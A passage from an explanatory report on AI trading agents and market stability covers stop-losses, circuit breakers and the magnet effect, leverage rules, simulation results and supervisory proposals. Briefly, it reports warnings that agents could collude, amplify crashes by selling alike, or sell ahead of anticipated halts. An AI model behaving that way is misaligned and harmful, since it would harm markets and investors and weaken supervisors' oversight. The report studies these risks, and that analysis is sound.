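A loss limit that stops an agent from trading differs from a stop-loss order, which sells the position once the loss reaches a set level. With stop-losses at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. Stop-losses attract individual investors, who expect to sell close to the chosen price, whereas an investor whose agent only stops trading remains exposed to any further fall. This exposure did little harm in the simulation, because other traders always brought the price back to its true value. After a permanent fall, however, an investor who sold early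 would have done better, so investors have a reason to prefer stop-losses even though they are more dangerous for the market.

Developers have not adopted the safer controls on their own. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt the agent that was independent of the language model. Seven came with code, but none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, however, and a broker running one might impose its own limits.

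### Halts and the rush to sell before them

There is evidence that a brief trading halt can stop a fall in prices. During the Flash Crash, the futures exchange paused trading in the stock-index contract for five seconds, and the price soon steadied and began to recover. In March 2020, American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the index had fallen 7%. The index didn't reach the 13% threshold for a second halt on any of those days. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed trading, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

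The main objection to trading halts is that they give people a reason to sell early. Suppose a market halts at a fall of 5% and prices are already down 4%. A fund that needs cash that day could sell now or risk being unable to sell. If enough funds sell, they cause the halt they feared. Subrahmanyam made this theoretical argument in 1994, and others have called this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. On 7 January it closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close that after the first halt, traders could expect the second. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so it's impossible to tell from this episode how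 much of the selling the rule caused.

Neither simulation tests for a magnet effect. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules that don't depend on the breaker, and Wang and Saxena measured how their models responded to prices without telling the models about a coming halt. A capable agent could read the exchange's rules, estimate the chance of a halt and sell before it happens. If many agents made the same estimate, they could all sell at once.

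### Leverage rules that do not tighten in a fall

A halt delays forced sales without removing them, because a firm above its risk limit still has to sell when trading resumes. Changing the limit itself could reduce what it has to sell. In their models of the leverage cycle, Aymanns, Farmer and colleagues compared value-at-risk limits, which tighten as forecast volatility rises, with rules that hold leverage constant or let it rise with volatility. They used a family of rules that can be written as

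target leverage = constant × (forecast volatility)^c

When c = −1, the rule works like value-at-risk in the international Basel standards for banks. Leverage stays constant when c = 0 and rises in proportion to volatility when c = 1.

A stability condition for a simplified version follows from the earlier spiral. Suppose the volatility forecast rises by k% for each 1% fall in the price. If c is negative, the target drops, and the bank has to sell |c| × k times its loss on top of the (leverage − 1) times that constant leverage requires. If c is positive, the higher target reduces the sale by the same amount. Each turn of the spiral therefore multiplies the fall by

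price impact × position × (leverage − 1 − c × k)

and the spiral settles if this is less than one. Take a bank with equity of 10, let each 100 sold lower the price by 1%, and set k at 10.

| Rule | Highest leverage at which the spiral settles |
|---|---|
| Leverage falls with volatility, c = −1 | 27 |
| Constant leverage, c = 0 | 32 |
| Leverage rises with volatility, c = 1 | 38 |

Aymanns and Farmer found the same pattern in their full model, where every rule had a leverage ceiling above which the market was unstable, and a rule that let leverage rise with volatility could raise that ceiling.

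Such a rule is dangerous because it lets a bank stay heavily indebted while it is losing money. A bank with a position of 215 and equity of 10 has a leverage of 21.5, and a 4.7% fall in price would wipe it out. If the price drops by 1% and the bank sells nothing, its leverage rises to about 27, and a further fall of 3.7% would wipe it out. In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, the best rule therefore depended on the bank's size. A rule like value-at-risk did best when the bank was small, its leverage was low and outside shocks were large, because its sales then had little effect on the market. For a large bank with high leverage, the best rule was close to constant leverage. Letting banks move more slowly towards their targets also greatly reduced the risk to the system.

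A single bank has little reason to switch from a value-at-risk limit to constant leverage. If it holds its position while others sell, it loses money from their selling, and they benefit from its restraint. Constant leverage also reduces its profits in calm periods, when the value-at-risk limit would let it borrow more.

These concerns apply to present markets whether or not AI makes the trades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes highly leveraged hedge funds that pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. According to the Bank's market contacts, such funds contributed to a rise in French bond yields by selling as they cut their debts. The UK bond market continued to work well, but the Bank warned that similar selling in a severe crisis could amplify price moves.

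### Agents that buy in a fall

Restraints can also stop agents that would have steadied a market. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, language models had this steadying effect when they were not given false commentary. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini bought after a fall in up to 67% of cases when its position was new.

An agent that buys when prices fall steadies the market only if it keeps buying. Gemini also sold in up to a third of cases once its position had lost money. Adding 400 Gemini agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 10.8%, though they did much less damage than DeepSeek agents.

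Kohli's results also differ by crisis. He replayed real share returns from seven periods of stress and added agents that managed 10% of the market. In the sudden fall of 2020, the agents deepened the total decline by 8.6 percentage points. In the long decline of 2008, they raised the market's lowest level by 1.5 percentage points, because they sold early and began buying again as volatility eased. Even in 2008, their trading at some stage pushed prices down by about 6%. The three restraints together reduced the extra fall in 2020 to 2.5 percentage points, but that estimate is very uncertain.

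A badly designed restraint can stop agents from buying as well as selling. Wang and Saxena at first capped each agent's holding at the 300 shares it started with, so no agent could add to its initial position. With the cap and the freeze in place, Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour fell from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored their normal trading and barely changed how far prices fell. The freeze also disrupted normal trading, stopping 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to 1.5.

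### What supervisors propose

Regulators can require restraints that no firm would adopt alone, and some already apply to conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena note that American brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders. But these rules apply to each firm separately, and a few hundred agents can together cause a crash while each stays within its own limits.

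The Bank of England has gone furthest in discussing joint behaviour. In June, its deputy governor for financial stability said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could then amplify volatility in a crisis. She asked whether supervisors could observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system, in addition to checking how well each firm uses its models. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

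Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for use if faulty AI models cause a collapse, without committing the Bank to it. Like any halt with a known trigger, it might encourage selling before the trigger is reached.

The other is to include public-policy goals in what agents try to achieve. In the example of 100 firms, an agent that counted the full benefit of 10 would accept a cost of 1, although its owner would receive only 0.1. This would address the collective-action problem directly, but the owner of such an agent would earn less than a competitor whose agent had no such goal. Supervisors would therefore have to require these goals of everyone and find a way to check what each agent is actually pursuing.

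The Bank is studying these questions with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. Their Project Logos puts language-model agents in a simulated market to find out which design features cause herding.

Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in May 2024 that trading agents might collude or worsen volatility, and said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. Personal responsibility gives a manager a reason to test an agent, but it works poorly when each of several hundred agents contributes a small part of a crash. In October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank published a speech by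 Hall, *Principals and Agents*, on 11 November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall again warned of collusion and volatility, and added that autonomous agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning traders who are ready to buy and sell.

The committee still considers the use of such agents in critical financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of these firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at 2%. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give their agents more authority. It also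 recognised that agents could drain deposits or move investments dangerously fast even if each worked as intended.

International work has so far concentrated on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, opened a consultation on responsible AI adoption on 10 June 2026. Business Quarter reports that the consultation's 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Better testing could reveal that an agent sells too readily, but not how many similar agents will be in the market.

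Measuring joint behaviour requires data from all of those firms. In Kohli's proposal, each firm would add up its clients' trades, and a secure system would combine the totals and add random noise, so that a supervisor saw only the market-wide figure. In 240 simulated markets, he tested an index that combined such figures with public prices and an estimate of price impact. In the markets he had held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. The index uses the same square-root rule as the simulation, which gives it an advantage it might not have in a real market.

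The data can still be useful despite the noise. With ten million clients, a breaker that used the noisy total reduced tail losses by 41%, the same as with exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was 24%, and the noise made the breaker restrict trading unnecessarily on many days.
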